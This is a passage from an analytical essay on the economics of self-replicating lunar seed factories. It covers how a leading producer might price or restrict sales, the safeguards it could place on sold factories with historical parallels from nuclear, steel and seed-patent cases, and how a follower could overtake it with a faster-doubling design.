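A follower could avoid theft and recruitment by buying a working seed factory from the leader, which would also send people to explain it. The difficulty for the leader is that a seed factory can copy itself. A country that wanted a hundred could buy one and, if the number doubled every year, have 128 after seven years, so the leader would gain a competitor in exchange for a single sale.

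The physicist Freeman Dyson imagined the sale of a seed factory in 1970. Freitas and Merkle quote his description of an "industrial development kit". A developing country could buy the kit for a small down payment, and it would grow into a complete set of basic industries within a few years. The buyer would have to keep people away while the system grew, but could then modify it freely. On those terms, a customer could use its new industries to make kits for its neighbours.

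The nearest real product to a seed factory is the RepRap, a desktop printer that can partly copy itself. Free Software Magazine's *RepRap, the replicating machine* pointed out that people who could not afford £395 for one could pool their money to buy it, then make others to give away. According to Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), imported sets of parts later became so cheap, at about $10 to $20, that the writer no longer thought printing them was worthwhile. But companies still sold ready-made printers for $1,200 to $2,500 when anyone could build a RepRap for about $500, because many customers would rather pay than spend time building and adjusting a machine. A country might similarly pay extra for a seed that worked immediately, but it would have to do so only once.

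### What the first seed would sell for

Even without copying, it is hard to keep the price of a long-lasting product high. Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, considered one owner of all the land in the United States. The owner would like to sell only some of it, at a high price, but could then earn more by selling the rest a little cheaper. As VoxEU's *Economic ideas Ronald Coase* explains, buyers who foresee this will wait, so the owner cannot get the high price. In the extreme case, the price falls immediately to what it would be with many competing sellers.

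The extreme case depends on strict assumptions. *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture* (McAfee and Wiseman, 2008) adds a tiny cost for the capacity to produce or sell. A seller will not pay for capacity to serve the last few customers, so buyers cannot count on the price falling and have less reason to wait. The seller then keeps at least 29.8 percent of the full monopoly profit. This result should help the leader, because the capacity to deliver seed factories includes rockets and installation crews and would be very expensive. However, the result applies to a single seller, and the leader's first customer could sell copies even if the leader promised never to sell a second seed.

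Boldrin and Levine (2005), in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, analyse a product that any buyer can copy as well as the inventor can. They assume that the inventor faces perfect competition from the moment of the first sale. Many economists would expect the price to collapse, leaving the inventor with nothing. Boldrin and Levine show that the first copy can still be valuable, because whoever buys it also gets all its descendants. In their simplest model, its price is

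q₀ = u′(1) + βδ u′(β) + (βδ)² u′(β²) + …

Here β is the number of copies that each copy becomes in one period, δ is the present value of a dollar received one period later, and u′(k) is the value of using one copy for one period when k copies exist. Each term is the discounted value of using all the descendants in one period.

Suppose a seed is worth $1 billion a year to its owner when it is the only one, the number of seeds doubles every year, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now. The price of the first seed then depends on how quickly each seed's value falls as seeds become more common.

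| Fall in the yearly value of one seed each time the number doubles | Price of the first seed |
|---|---|
| 75 percent | $1.8 billion |
| 50 percent | $10 billion |
| 30 percent | $35 billion for the first ten years alone |

In the last case, the price has no upper limit until the industry runs out of room or materials. Boldrin and Levine find that faster copying raises the price of the first unit when demand is this responsive to price, and lowers it when demand is unresponsive. In this example, the first seed's price cannot fall below $1 billion, because there is only one seed to use for the first year, however many there are later. If copying took a month instead of a year, that minimum would fall to about $83 million, the value of being the only owner for one copying period.

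In the middle case, the price of a seed halves every year, but a buyer has no reason to wait. A buyer that pays $10 billion gets $1 billion of use in the first year and then has two seeds worth $5 billion each. Coase's landowner cannot offer this, because land does not replicate. By year four there are 16 seeds, each worth $625 million if their owners can trade them freely.

Imported parts could lower these prices. Boldrin and Levine give the example of DVDs that a company delivers to customers and then collects. Once there are so many discs that watching one is worth only the cost of delivering it, another disc is worth nothing. Similarly, if every seed factory needed a fixed quantity of imported chips, extra seeds would be worthless once their output was worth no more than the chips. A leader that also made the chips might then earn more from them than from the seeds.

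Economists disagree about whether competition would usually repay inventors. Pollock (2005) calls Boldrin and Levine's distinction between fixed costs and indivisibilities "obscure and ultimately groundless". The dispute matters most to anyone deciding whether to develop a seed factory. A leader that already has a working one cannot recover its development costs by refusing to sell, so it only needs to consider whether the price covers what it would give up by selling.

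### Selling for profit and selling for share

How much a sale sets the leader back depends on its goals. In year four of the running example, the leader has 16 seeds' worth of machines, or 1,600 tonnes. If it sells one seed, it loses a sixteenth of its industry, which it can replace in about five weeks. A leader that wants profit should therefore sell if the price is worth more than five weeks' growth plus the customers it will later lose to the buyer.

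A leader that wants the largest possible share of space industry would have much more to lose by selling. Suppose the rival would otherwise build its own seed in year twelve. Without a sale, the leader would then have 4,096 times as much industry as the rival, or about 99.98 percent of the total. If the leader sells one of its 16 seeds in year four, it has 15 times as much as the rival, or about 94 percent of the total, and the ratio stays there if both industries double at the same rate. Building an extra seed for the buyer instead gives almost the same result.

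| Year in which the leader sells one seed | Leader's share afterwards | Buyer's seeds in year twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93.8% | 256 |
| 6 | 98.4% | 64 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 16 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 4 |
| No sale | 99.98% | 1, which it builds itself |

A leader that wants both income and share has a reason to delay, since each year of waiting halves the share it gives up. But each year of waiting also halves what the buyer gains by year twelve, so the buyer should offer less. The leader may also have to sell to more than one country. If it sold one seed factory to each of five countries in year four, it would keep 11 of its 16 factories, or 69 percent.

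Resale would do little damage to the leader's share. If the buyer doubles its stock of machines and sells half of them to a third country, the two together still own 6 percent of the total. But the leader would lose a possible customer and control over who owns the technology.

An early sale reduces the leader's share far more if the industry grows slowly. With a five-year doubling time, the leader has only 174 tonnes in year four, and selling a 100-tonne seed would leave it smaller than its customer. If it instead waited for the rival to build its own seed in year twelve, it would still have an 84 percent share.

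### Reasons to sell anyway

Early lunar factories may make little that anybody on Earth wants, so seeds could be their most valuable product. The income could pay for launches and imported chips. A buyer might also control an icy site that the leader needs, or make a part that nobody else can make. If a shortage of that part lengthened the leader's doubling time from 12 months to 15, the leader would complete 6.4 doublings instead of eight between years four and twelve, and would end up about a third as large as it would have been. For a leader that wants profit, giving up one seed in 16 would be a much smaller loss. A leader that cares only about share might still refuse to sell, because even with the slower growth it would have more than 99.9 percent of the total when the rival built its first seed.

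Some leaders would sell to gain allies. In the 1950s the Soviet Union supplied China with whole factories. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) describes this as part of a wider strategy to limit American influence. China was to pay world market prices for the machinery, using a Soviet loan a tenth the size of the one it had requested. The two countries signed their alliance in 1950, and the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960. If a leader sold an ally one seed factory and the number of factories doubled every year, the ally could have 1,024 of them if the alliance broke down ten years later.

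The leader might also sell because it fears an attack. A rival that expects to be 4,096 times smaller has a strong reason to sabotage the leader's industry while it still can. Suppose an attack would destroy everything the leader has, and selling the rival a seed would remove the danger completely. Selling would then give the leader a larger expected share if the chance of an attack without a sale were more than about 6 percent. This threshold would be higher if an attack would destroy only part of the industry, or if the buyer might attack anyway with what it had bought.

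### Competing sellers and a single seller

These calculations treat the leader as one decision-maker, which may be wrong if the leader is a country. In Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson expects competing American companies to sell new technologies around the world unless their government stops them. To secure a larger share of future world output, the government would have to block many sales that would make the country richer. He also thinks many Americans would dislike cutting off other democracies and making everyone poorer, including themselves.

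Competition makes it difficult for any one company to refuse a sale. Suppose two companies in the leading country own eight seeds each. If one refuses to sell a seed to a foreign rival, the other can sell one instead, so the rival still gets its seed and the company that refused earns nothing. Both companies may therefore offer a seed even if each would prefer that neither did, and they would have to undercut each other to win the sale.

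Davidson also argues that much of the production would take place abroad. In his scenario, American companies can supply enormous amounts of AI labour, but most of the workers, factories and raw materials it needs are in other countries. The companies would compete to supply AI to those factories, which would build the first self-replicating robots. Each generation would then build the next one nearby, so most of the robots would stay outside the United States. A ban on foreign sales would sharply reduce the companies' income, and Chinese competitors might take the business. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could eventually buy the foreign factories, or instruct their AI systems not to help other firms copy the technology.

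The Moon has no foreign factories, but the argument about location could still apply to the first seed, because the leader must build it on Earth and may depend on foreign suppliers for many of its machines. Those suppliers would learn what the machines had to do and might sell similar ones to a follower.

A leader that was united enough could refuse to sell. Davidson thinks the most likely case is the United States and its allies extending their existing export controls on AI chips to shut out authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power could also use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, and block any trade that helped foreign countries catch up. The economic loss might not last long. Davidson considers a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, but an economy that doubled every year would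 recover in about 19 months. Ending trade gradually could avoid the drop.

A single company would find it easier to refuse to sell than a country would, because fewer people would have to agree. Davidson thinks a company would be more likely to make only the deals that help it pull ahead, although its government would have strong security reasons to intervene. He is less certain about how technology would spread than about anything else in the essay. The single-seller case deserves more weight for space industry than he gives it for the whole economy, because very few organisations can land 100 tonnes on the Moon. There may be only one possible seller for several years, so a follower should not count on competition to bring it an offer.

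### What Chinese steel plants got from the Soviet Union

A seller may agree to a deal and still not deliver everything the buyer needs. In the Soviet sales to China, some plants received everything in the agreement and others only part of it.

The programme, known as the 156 Projects, aimed to reproduce whole Soviet factories in China. Its total value was about 45 percent of China's GDP in 1949. Twenty of the projects were for steel, with 304 plants to be copied from 14 Soviet ones. Under the agreements, each project was to receive modern Soviet machinery and training from Soviet experts, who would stay three years on average. The experts taught engineers mathematics, physics, chemistry and planning, and showed technicians how to operate the machines.

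Deliveries soon fell behind. Soviet factories could not keep up with the orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of the equipment. The experts first had to learn to use machines that were new even in the Soviet Union, and their translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. In the meantime, the Chinese plants ran on old domestic equipment. In July 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped supplying machinery, so the plants received no more Soviet equipment beyond what had already arrived.

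| What the plant had received | Number of plants | Steel output |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery and training | 98 | Above plants with machinery alone by 7.9% after two years, 19.1% after 20 and 48.7% after 40 |
| Machinery alone | 91 | Above plants with neither by 12.0% in year seven, with no significant gain in the first two years or after 20 |
| Neither | 115 | Mostly flat |

Giorcelli and Li argue that accidents and delays, rather than a plant's prospects, decided which group each plant joined. Before the transfers, the three groups had similar output, productivity and staff, and their performance had followed the same trend. China also had little chance to send machines to its best plants, because each set of machines was for a copy of a particular Soviet factory.

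Three plants meant to copy the same one in Volgograd illustrate the difference. Baotou received its blast furnace and its training, and an American specialist who visited in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel there. Tangshan received its furnace, but the experts had to go home before they could visit. There he saw workers copying Soviet designs "without thinking", with many flawed products and an enormous amount of scrap. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan and the replacement never came, so that plant was still using its old equipment.

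The trained plants kept improving because their engineers could do more than operate the original machines. During the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little contact with foreign industry, these plants developed new steelmaking processes, made more high-quality steel and adopted modern machinery that eventually replaced the Soviet equipment. Plants that received only machinery did no better on these measures than plants that received nothing. Suppliers and customers of the trained plants also benefited, but those of the other plants did not.

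The Soviet Union had itself bought this kind of knowledge. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* describes how Soviet industry brought in Western know-how and specialists during the First Five-Year Plan, which began in 1928. Some of the management methods that Soviet experts taught in China had come from the United States in the early 1930s. A buyer that learns how a technology works can therefore become a seller within a generation, even when the factories cannot copy themselves.

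The output figures may be inflated because managers in a planned economy had reasons to exaggerate, although Giorcelli and Li point out that other steelmakers checked the reports and that state customers knew how much steel they had received. No group received training alone, so the study cannot show what training would have been worth without the machines. A Western embargo lasted until at least 1978, so the ability to replace old machinery without foreign help was probably worth more to these plants than it would be to a buyer with several suppliers.

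A steel plant cannot make another steel plant. By 1960 China had 189 plants with Soviet machinery, but it still lacked the resources and skilled people to reproduce them. A seed factory with full closure can copy itself, so even an untrained buyer could multiply its machines. But the buyer would struggle to improve them while the leader moved on to better ones.

A buyer without instructors could also lose time at the start. The Chinese steel plants that received only machinery showed no significant gain for two years. If a buyer took delivery of a seed in year four and needed two years to get it working, the leader would be 60 times as large when the buyer's industry began to double, instead of 15 times. Fewer than a third of the Chinese plants received both the machinery and the training they were due. A buyer should therefore treat training as part of the product and hold back much of the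 payment until its own staff have used the seed to make a working copy.

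## Safeguards on a seed factory that is sold

A seller that attaches conditions to a seed factory might earn money from the sale without creating a serious competitor. Suppose again that a leader with 16 seeds sells one in year four and both industries can double every year. If a safeguard limited the buyer to eight seeds, the leader would have 99.8 percent of the combined industry in year twelve instead of 94 percent.

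Most proposals for such safeguards come from people who worried about microscopic machines copying themselves out of control. The Foresight Institute, an American nanotechnology organisation, developed guidelines after a workshop in February 1999. But a customer, unlike a runaway machine, may spend years and billions of dollars deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards. Jacobstein (2006) concedes in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most guidelines and built-in controls.

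### Patented and sterile seeds

Farmers already buy a product that copies itself. Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybeans are genetically modified to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. One seed grows into a plant with dozens of beans, all with the same modification. Monsanto therefore sold the seed under a licence that let farmers plant it for one season and eat or sell the crop, but not replant it.

Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, kept to the licence for his main crop. For a riskier late-season crop, he bought cheap soybeans from a grain elevator, which buys farmers' harvests and resells them for food and animal feed. He planted them, sprayed them with glyphosate to kill any that were not Roundup Ready, and saved seed from the survivors. He harvested eight crops this way. Monsanto sued, and a court awarded it $84,456.

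In May 2013, the US Supreme Court upheld the award 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bowman v. Monsanto Co*. Justice Elena Kagan explained in the opinion (published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency) that the buyer of a patented article may use or resell it but may not make new ones. Otherwise, the patent would protect the inventor for a single sale instead of 20 years. The court rejected Bowman's argument that the beans had copied themselves, noting that he had planted, sprayed and harvested them.

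The court limited its ruling to the facts of the case. It left open what would happen if a product copied itself outside the buyer's control, or as a necessary step in using it for something else. The owner of a small lunar seed might argue that the seed has to grow before it can make anything useful.

A patent also depends on a court that can make the buyer obey. Bowman lived in the United States, but a foreign government could ignore an American judgment. Detection also takes time. If a buyer started with one seed factory and secretly doubled the number every year for eight years, it would have 256 by the time the seller went to court.

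Sterile seeds would prevent replanting without the seller having to go to court. In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and a seed company, Delta and Pine Land, patented a way to make a crop grow normally but produce seeds that could not germinate. Before delivery, the seller would treat the seed with a chemical that set off the necessary genetic changes. Critics called this "Terminator" technology and feared that it would force poor farmers to buy new seed every year. Monsanto promised in 1999 not to commercialise it. The opposition was strong enough that no company has sold such seeds, so nobody knows how well the technology would have worked on farms.

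A seller could make a factory sterile by leaving out the machines it needs to copy itself. In the NASA report *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, von Tiesenhausen (1982) suggested that a factory could dismantle these machines and reuse the parts once it had made enough copies. But he added that the industry could convert part of its production plant back if it needed to grow again. A buyer with suitable designs could do the same.

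### Limits on the number of copies

A seller could also allow some copying and then stop it. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) uses human cells as a model. Telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, shorten each time a cell divides, and most cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions.

A counter that limits how many times a factory can copy itself would have to run down in both the original and the copy, as telomeres do when a cell divides. If each factory could make three copies, and each copy started with a new allowance of three, the number of factories could grow forever. If each round of copying instead left both the original and the copy with one fewer round, a limit of three rounds would give the buyer at most eight factories.

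This limit would greatly reduce what a buyer would pay. One illustration is the case in the earlier pricing example where a seed's yearly value halves each time the number of seeds in the world doubles.

| Copying allowed | Most that the seed is worth to the buyer |
|---|---|
| None | $1.8 billion |
| Three rounds, for eight factories in total | $4.0 billion |
| Unlimited | $10 billion |

Ellery warns that counters are vulnerable to "cancerous runaway". Many cancer cells can keep dividing because they produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. A buyer would have a strong reason to reset the counter deliberately, since doing so could be worth up to $6 billion in this example.

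### Instructions that stay with the seller

The seller could keep the design files and send the factory instructions only as they were needed. Ralph Merkle proposed this for molecular machines and called it the broadcast architecture. A central computer holds the plans, and the machines that build only need to follow simple commands. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, where the nucleus sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins without a copy of the plans. The 1980 NASA team had also noted that workers on Earth could run a lunar factory this way.

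The company Zyvex proposed tiny robot arms that would assemble more robot arms from ready-made parts. Freitas and Merkle call this system "inherently safe" because the arms depend on outside sources for parts, power and computer signals.

A broadcast factory is cheaper to build because it needs less computing equipment, and the seller can quickly switch it to a new product. But the seller would see everything the buyer made, and a lost signal would stop production.

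The buyer could also record the instructions. The 1980 team estimated 272 billion bits for a whole seed, or only about 8,600 bits per second over a one-year copying cycle. Encryption would protect the signal on its way to the Moon, but the commands must be decrypted before the motors can carry them out, and the buyer could record them then. The seller might require a new code for each copy, but *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* points out that somebody could modify the design to bypass such codes.

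A recording of one copying cycle would show only what happened in that cycle, so it would not show how to clear a jammed furnace if none had jammed. But the buyer could record every factory it owned, and after a few doublings it would probably have seen most of the common faults.

Alternatively, the seller could store the instructions in a locked controller inside the factory that erases them if somebody opens it. Freitas and Merkle reproduce related Foresight guidelines, such as encrypting the instructions so that any copying error scrambles them, and routing control signals throughout the machine so that no section works alone. These measures would make the factory harder to repair, and a false alarm could shut it down.

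The lock conflicts with the aim of making every part locally. A factory that makes its own controllers must have their design, including the lock, in its files. To keep that design from the buyer, the seller would have to make the controllers itself and ship one for every new factory. The buyer's growth would then depend on those deliveries.

### A part scarce enough to control the buyer

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben propose deliberately making a lunar replicator depend on two imports, which would serve as "kill switches". People on Earth would control its supply of salt, since sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. The factory would need the salt for motor magnets, clear glass, silicone and the process that extracts its metals. It would also need tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material for magnets, tool steel and vacuum tubes, and a depot at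 the lunar south pole would control that supply. Withholding either supply would cripple the industry.

They recognise that a central depot would become a bottleneck as the number of factories grew, and that withholding salt would not work on Mars. Withholding salt might also take effect slowly on the Moon, because the factory would recycle some of its salt and the buyer could stockpile more.

A part that gives the seller control also gives the buyer a reason to learn to make it. Suppose every new factory needs a locked controller, which the seller supplies for $100 million. The buyer starts with one factory and doubles its number of factories every year. Developing its own controller would cost $5 billion and take five years.

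| Year | Controllers bought that year | Cost that year | Total spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 5 | 16 | $1.6 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 8 | 128 | $12.8 billion | $25.5 billion |

If the buyer starts development immediately and its own controllers are cheap to make, the programme pays for itself in year seven. The seller could weaken this incentive by charging only $1 million, which would delay the payback until year thirteen. But even if the controllers were free, the buyer would be vulnerable to a cutoff. If deliveries stopped in year five and the buyer had no programme of its own, it would not grow for five years, while the leader grew 32-fold.

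The seller's control therefore lasts only about as long as the buyer needs to replace the part. The seller could slow the buyer's growth during that time by rationing the controllers. If it delivered one a year, the buyer would have six factories after five years instead of 32, which would put it almost two and a half years behind. But rationing would also give the buyer more reason to hurry. Adding a second scarce part would make independence more expensive but would not necessarily delay it, because the buyer could develop both parts at once.

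### Fuel and inspections at nuclear plants

Nuclear suppliers have tried several of these conditions. A reactor that burns enriched uranium makes its owner depend on one of the few countries that can enrich it, but one that burns natural uranium does not. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with CIRUS, a research reactor that burned natural uranium, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for international inspections.

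India learned to make the fuel and built a plant to extract plutonium from it after use. In May 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its promise.

Canada then cut off nuclear assistance to India. It had been helping to build two power reactors in Rajasthan, and the first was already running. India finished the second without Canada in 1981 and later built more based on the same design. The cut-off slowed India's programme, but it came too late to keep India from learning the technology.

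Nuclear suppliers now usually insist on inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors check records, measure nuclear material, and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. Inspectors of a seed factory could count its machines and compare the metal entering the plant with the products leaving it. The buyer would have to show them its sites and probably some of its own improvements.

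Inspectors would have to visit more often if the factories copied themselves quickly. Suppose the buyer hides one seed the day after an annual inspection. A year later, the inspectors would be looking for two seeds if the doubling time were one year, or 4,096 if it were one month.

An inspection also achieves little if nobody acts on the result. North Korea expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Jacobstein favours unpredictable inspections followed by swift penalties, and expects treaties to be easier to verify when the inspectors have better technology than those they inspect. A leader would have that advantage over its customers at first. Rothblatt proposes a treaty under which member countries would screen customers and prosecute anyone who broke into a self-replicating product. This could help against smugglers, but is unlikely to lead a government to prosecute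 itself if it was the one that broke in.

### Guarding American technology at foreign launch sites

Space companies have to keep control of their hardware in a foreign country even when they are not selling it. The United States signs technology safeguards agreements with countries that want to launch American rockets or satellites. These agreements typically let American staff control who goes near the equipment and require the host to return any debris after a crash. The host gets launch business but learns very little about the technology.

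Some host countries find such safeguards too restrictive. Brazil signed an agreement with the United States in 2000 for its Alcântara launch site, but its congress did not ratify it. Critics objected to American control over Brazilian territory and to a ban on using the launch income to develop Brazil's own rockets. Brazil signed and ratified a revised agreement only in 2019.

Guards and sealed containers protect equipment as long as nothing goes wrong. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket carrying an American-built Intelsat satellite crashed shortly after liftoff. Insurers wanted outside experts to examine the Chinese investigation before they covered more launches, so engineers from two American satellite companies, Loral and Hughes, joined a review. The Chinese engineers suspected one section of the guidance unit. The reviewers suggested that the fault might be in a different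 section, and the Chinese later traced it there.

The American government said the companies had done this work without the required export licence. In 2002 Loral agreed to pay $20 million to settle this and other charges, and in 2003 Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, agreed to pay $32 million. A congressional committee concluded that the advice could also help China improve its missiles, but the companies denied doing any serious harm.

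A seller of seed factories would face the same problem after a breakdown. The buyer would want its factory running again, and the seller's engineers would want to satisfy their customer, so both would have a reason to discuss the fault openly. The seller could have its own staff make every repair in private, but the buyer would then have to wait for them to reach the Moon.

### Leasing the factory

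Under a lease, the seller would own the factory and all its copies, and the customer would pay for their use or their products. Russia has a similar arrangement at Akkuyu in Turkey, where a Russian-controlled company is building a nuclear power station that it will own and operate. Turkey has agreed to buy much of the electricity.

A lease would suit a customer that wanted satellites more than an industry. The customer would gain much less practical experience, though, and training was what allowed Chinese steel plants to keep improving after the Soviet experts left.

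The customer could also refuse to give the factory back. Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, but the British staff left and a boycott stopped most exports until 1954. A government that seized a lunar factory would be less vulnerable to a boycott, because its lunar industry could grow without selling anything. But the government would still need people who could run the factory, so a seller that relied on a lease would want to keep the most difficult jobs for its own staff.

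### When the seller stops supplying

A buyer that keeps every promise can still lose its supplies because of a political dispute. In 1963 the United States agreed to provide enriched uranium for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress passed a law that required countries receiving American nuclear fuel to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India refused to accept new conditions on an existing contract, and the deliveries stopped. France took over the supply in the early 1980s, so Tarapur kept running. A country that bought the first seed factory on the market would have no second supplier.

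The damage would depend on what the seller withheld. If the part were needed only to build new factories, the existing ones would continue to work. At the 5 percent annual loss assumed earlier for settlement equipment, about 77 percent of the machines would remain after five years. If the factory needed instructions from the seller for every task, production would stop the day the seller withheld them. A buyer would therefore do better to rely on the seller for a controller for each new factory than for a constant signal, even though the seller could use either to stop the buyer's growth.

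The buyer could ask for enough controllers to last until it could make its own. In the earlier example, a five-year stock would be 31 controllers and cost $3.1 billion. A seller that agreed would lose its control over the buyer's growth for that time. The two sides might instead deposit the controller's design with a neutral country, which would release it if the seller stopped deliveries without good cause. They would then have to agree on what counted as good cause, and the seller would have to trust the neutral country not to build a controller for itself.

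## Overtaking with a later generation that doubles faster

A follower that can't buy a seed factory on acceptable terms could leapfrog the leader's design by developing a better one. Copying at best keeps the lead from growing, but a follower whose factories double faster will eventually catch up however far behind it starts, provided that the leader doesn't adopt the faster design and neither side runs out of material first.

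### When the two industries draw level

Suppose the leader's industry doubles every T₁ years. The follower starts D years later with a seed of the same size that doubles every T₂ years. By year t, the leader has doubled t ÷ T₁ times and the follower (t − D) ÷ T₂ times. The two industries are the same size when these numbers are equal, which happens when

t = D × T₁ ÷ (T₁ − T₂)

In the running example, D is four years and T₁ is one year. If the follower's seed doubles every six months, the follower catches up in year eight, when each side has 25,600 tonnes. With a seed four times as large, it would catch up in year six.

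A slightly better design is of little use to the follower, which has to double in about 11 months or less to overtake the leader before the asteroid belt is used up. With an 11-month doubling time, the follower catches up in year 48. With 11.5 months, it would need until year 96, but the leader alone would have used up the belt by about year 55.

### How long the leader has to respond

The leader can stay ahead by adopting the new technology before the follower catches up. It has D × T₂ ÷ (T₁ − T₂) years from the follower's start to do so, or four years if the new design doubles every six months. A leader that switches after two years keeps a 4-fold lead, down from 16-fold.

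This assumes that the leader can upgrade all its machines at once, perhaps with new software or a better furnace. If the new design needs completely different machines, the old factories have to build them. In year six, the leader's 6,400 tonnes of old machines could build a new 100-tonne seed about every eight days. But they still work at the old pace, so in the long run the leader has only as much new industry as if it had instantly converted a fraction T₂ ÷ T₁ of its machines, which is half in this example. To stay ahead, it must start building the new machines while it is still more than twice the follower's size, which shortens the deadline from four years to three.

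| Follower's doubling time | Draws level in year | Leader's deadline if it can upgrade its machines | Leader's deadline if old machines must build new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 48 | 44 years | About 43 years |
| 9 months | 16 | 12 years | About 11 years |
| 6 months | 8 | 4 years | 3 years |
| 3 months | 5.3 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 1 month | 4.4 | About 4 months | About 2 weeks |

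A leader that watched only the gap in tonnes could easily miss the deadline. With the six-month design, the gap grows from 1,500 tonnes in year four to 6,400 in year seven, then disappears within a year. It stops growing once the follower's yearly output matches the leader's, which is also when the three-year deadline expires.

The leader also has to learn how the new seed works, so now it needs the stolen files or hired engineers. If learning took four years, the middle estimate for past technologies, the leader would be too late. But it would probably have some warning, since the companies in Edwin Mansfield's survey typically heard of a rival's plans within 18 months. If the follower spent five years on its design, a leader that heard of it that quickly would have three and a half years to prepare before the new seed started work.

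A follower might also grow faster without inventing anything, by putting more of its output into new factories. AI Frontiers estimates a one-year doubling time for an automated economy on Earth. That would rise to about 20 months if the economy reinvested only half of its output. If the leader reinvested half, a follower that started four years later and reinvested everything would overtake it ten years after the leader started. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that authoritarian countries might gain an advantage over democracies by reinvesting more. A leader could respond to this more easily than to a new machine, since it would only have to consume less.

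### Why an experienced leader might not switch

Experience with an old technology can make a better one look worse. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) models two countries, Britain and America, that produce food and manufactured goods. They are equally good at producing food. In manufacturing, each country becomes more productive as it gains experience with a technology, quickly at first and then more slowly. Firms learn from others in their own country but not from those abroad. Britain starts ahead in manufacturing, so it manufactures more and pulls further ahead.

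Then a new technology appears. It would be better than the old one for producers with equal experience of both, but British firms have so much experience with the old one that switching would make them less productive. American firms pay lower wages, so they can make a profit with a method that is less productive than Britain's. For example, if people spend two-thirds of their income on manufactured goods, British wages in the model are twice as high as American ones. The new technology is then profitable in America if it starts out more than half as productive as Britain's old one. American firms improve quickly while British firms have little left to learn, and America may eventually overtake Britain. America then has the high wages and the experience, and could lose its lead in the same way.

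A British firm would not switch early even if it foresaw all this, because its productivity would be lower at first and what it learned would benefit every other British firm. It would do better to wait until the new technology became cheaper, but if every firm waits, nobody in Britain gains the experience.

Brezis and colleagues give four conditions for leapfrogging:

- The leader's wages are much higher than the challenger's.
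- Experienced producers find the new technology unproductive at first.
- Experience with the old technology is not much use with the new one.
- The new technology can eventually become much more productive.

A faster-doubling seed meets the last condition by definition, but it might well look unproductive at first. Suppose the follower's new seed doubles every 18 months for its first three years, while engineers fix its faults, and every six months after that. By year seven, the leader's advantage has grown from 16-fold to 32-fold and the new design looks like a failure, but the follower still catches up in year twelve.

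The other two conditions are less likely to hold. Wages matter less when factories have few workers, although a follower that never mastered the old design has less to give up by trying a new one. The leader's experience with lunar dust, mining and power would probably remain useful, but its experience with electronics might not if the new design replaced microchips with vacuum tubes.

Who owns the leader's industry may matter more. Unlike a British firm in the model, a single owner keeps everything it learns from trying a new design, so it has a reason to try one. In year four, it could set aside 100 of its 1,600 tonnes of machines for a trial, which would delay its growth by about five weeks. If many companies own the industry and quickly learn from each other, each might wait for another to go first. Brezis and colleagues point out that a well-informed government could pay firms to switch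 early.

Single owners can also be slow to innovate. An established monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Brezis and colleagues cite work showing that a monopolist would still invent before its rivals if it knew exactly what research would produce. When the outcome is uncertain, the monopolist may put less effort into research than its rivals do. A leader that wanted mainly to stay ahead, rather than to profit from its existing factories, would have a stronger reason to innovate.

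### Three leaders that faced a new technology

Brezis and colleagues' main historical example is the Netherlands. In the 18th century, the Dutch led in shipping, banking and trade and showed little interest in spinning cotton, which the somewhat poorer English took up. In 1700, Dutch income per head was $440 and Britain's was $288, at 1970 American prices. By 1820, Britain was ahead by $454 to $400. This fits the model, but the Dutch meanwhile suffered wars and French occupation, so cotton is only part of the explanation. Brezis and colleagues also suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States. Japan's growth then stalled, and its income per head, adjusted for prices, never passed America's.

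American steelmaking is a closer comparison because the new technology was much faster. In 1952 an Austrian company began commercial production with the basic oxygen furnace, which refined a batch of steel in under an hour, while the open-hearth furnaces that dominated the American industry took around ten hours. The first oxygen furnaces were small, and American companies had recently spent heavily on open hearths. A small American producer, McLouth, adopted the new process in 1954, but the two largest, U.S. Steel and Bethlehem, waited about another decade. Japanese companies switched faster, and by 1970 oxygen furnaces made about four-fifths of Japan's steel and about half of America's. Japan became the larger producer around 1980. Its economy was also growing faster, so the furnaces do not explain the whole change.

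Britain's navy switched to armoured ships in time to keep its lead. In 1858 France began building *Gloire*, an armoured warship that threatened to make Britain's larger wooden fleet obsolete. Britain ordered its own armoured ship, HMS *Warrior*, in May 1859, six months before *Gloire* was launched, and completed it about a year after France completed *Gloire*. *Gloire* had a wooden hull under its armour, partly because French industry could not easily supply iron hulls. Britain had the world's largest iron and shipbuilding industries, and within a few years it had the stronger armoured fleet.

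The navy had advantages that the British firms in the model lacked. A single government could decide to switch, and Britain's experience with iron and steam engines was directly useful. A united leader in replicating industry would probably have similar advantages, so the naval case is a better guide to how it would respond than Dutch cotton is.

### Whether to wait for a better design

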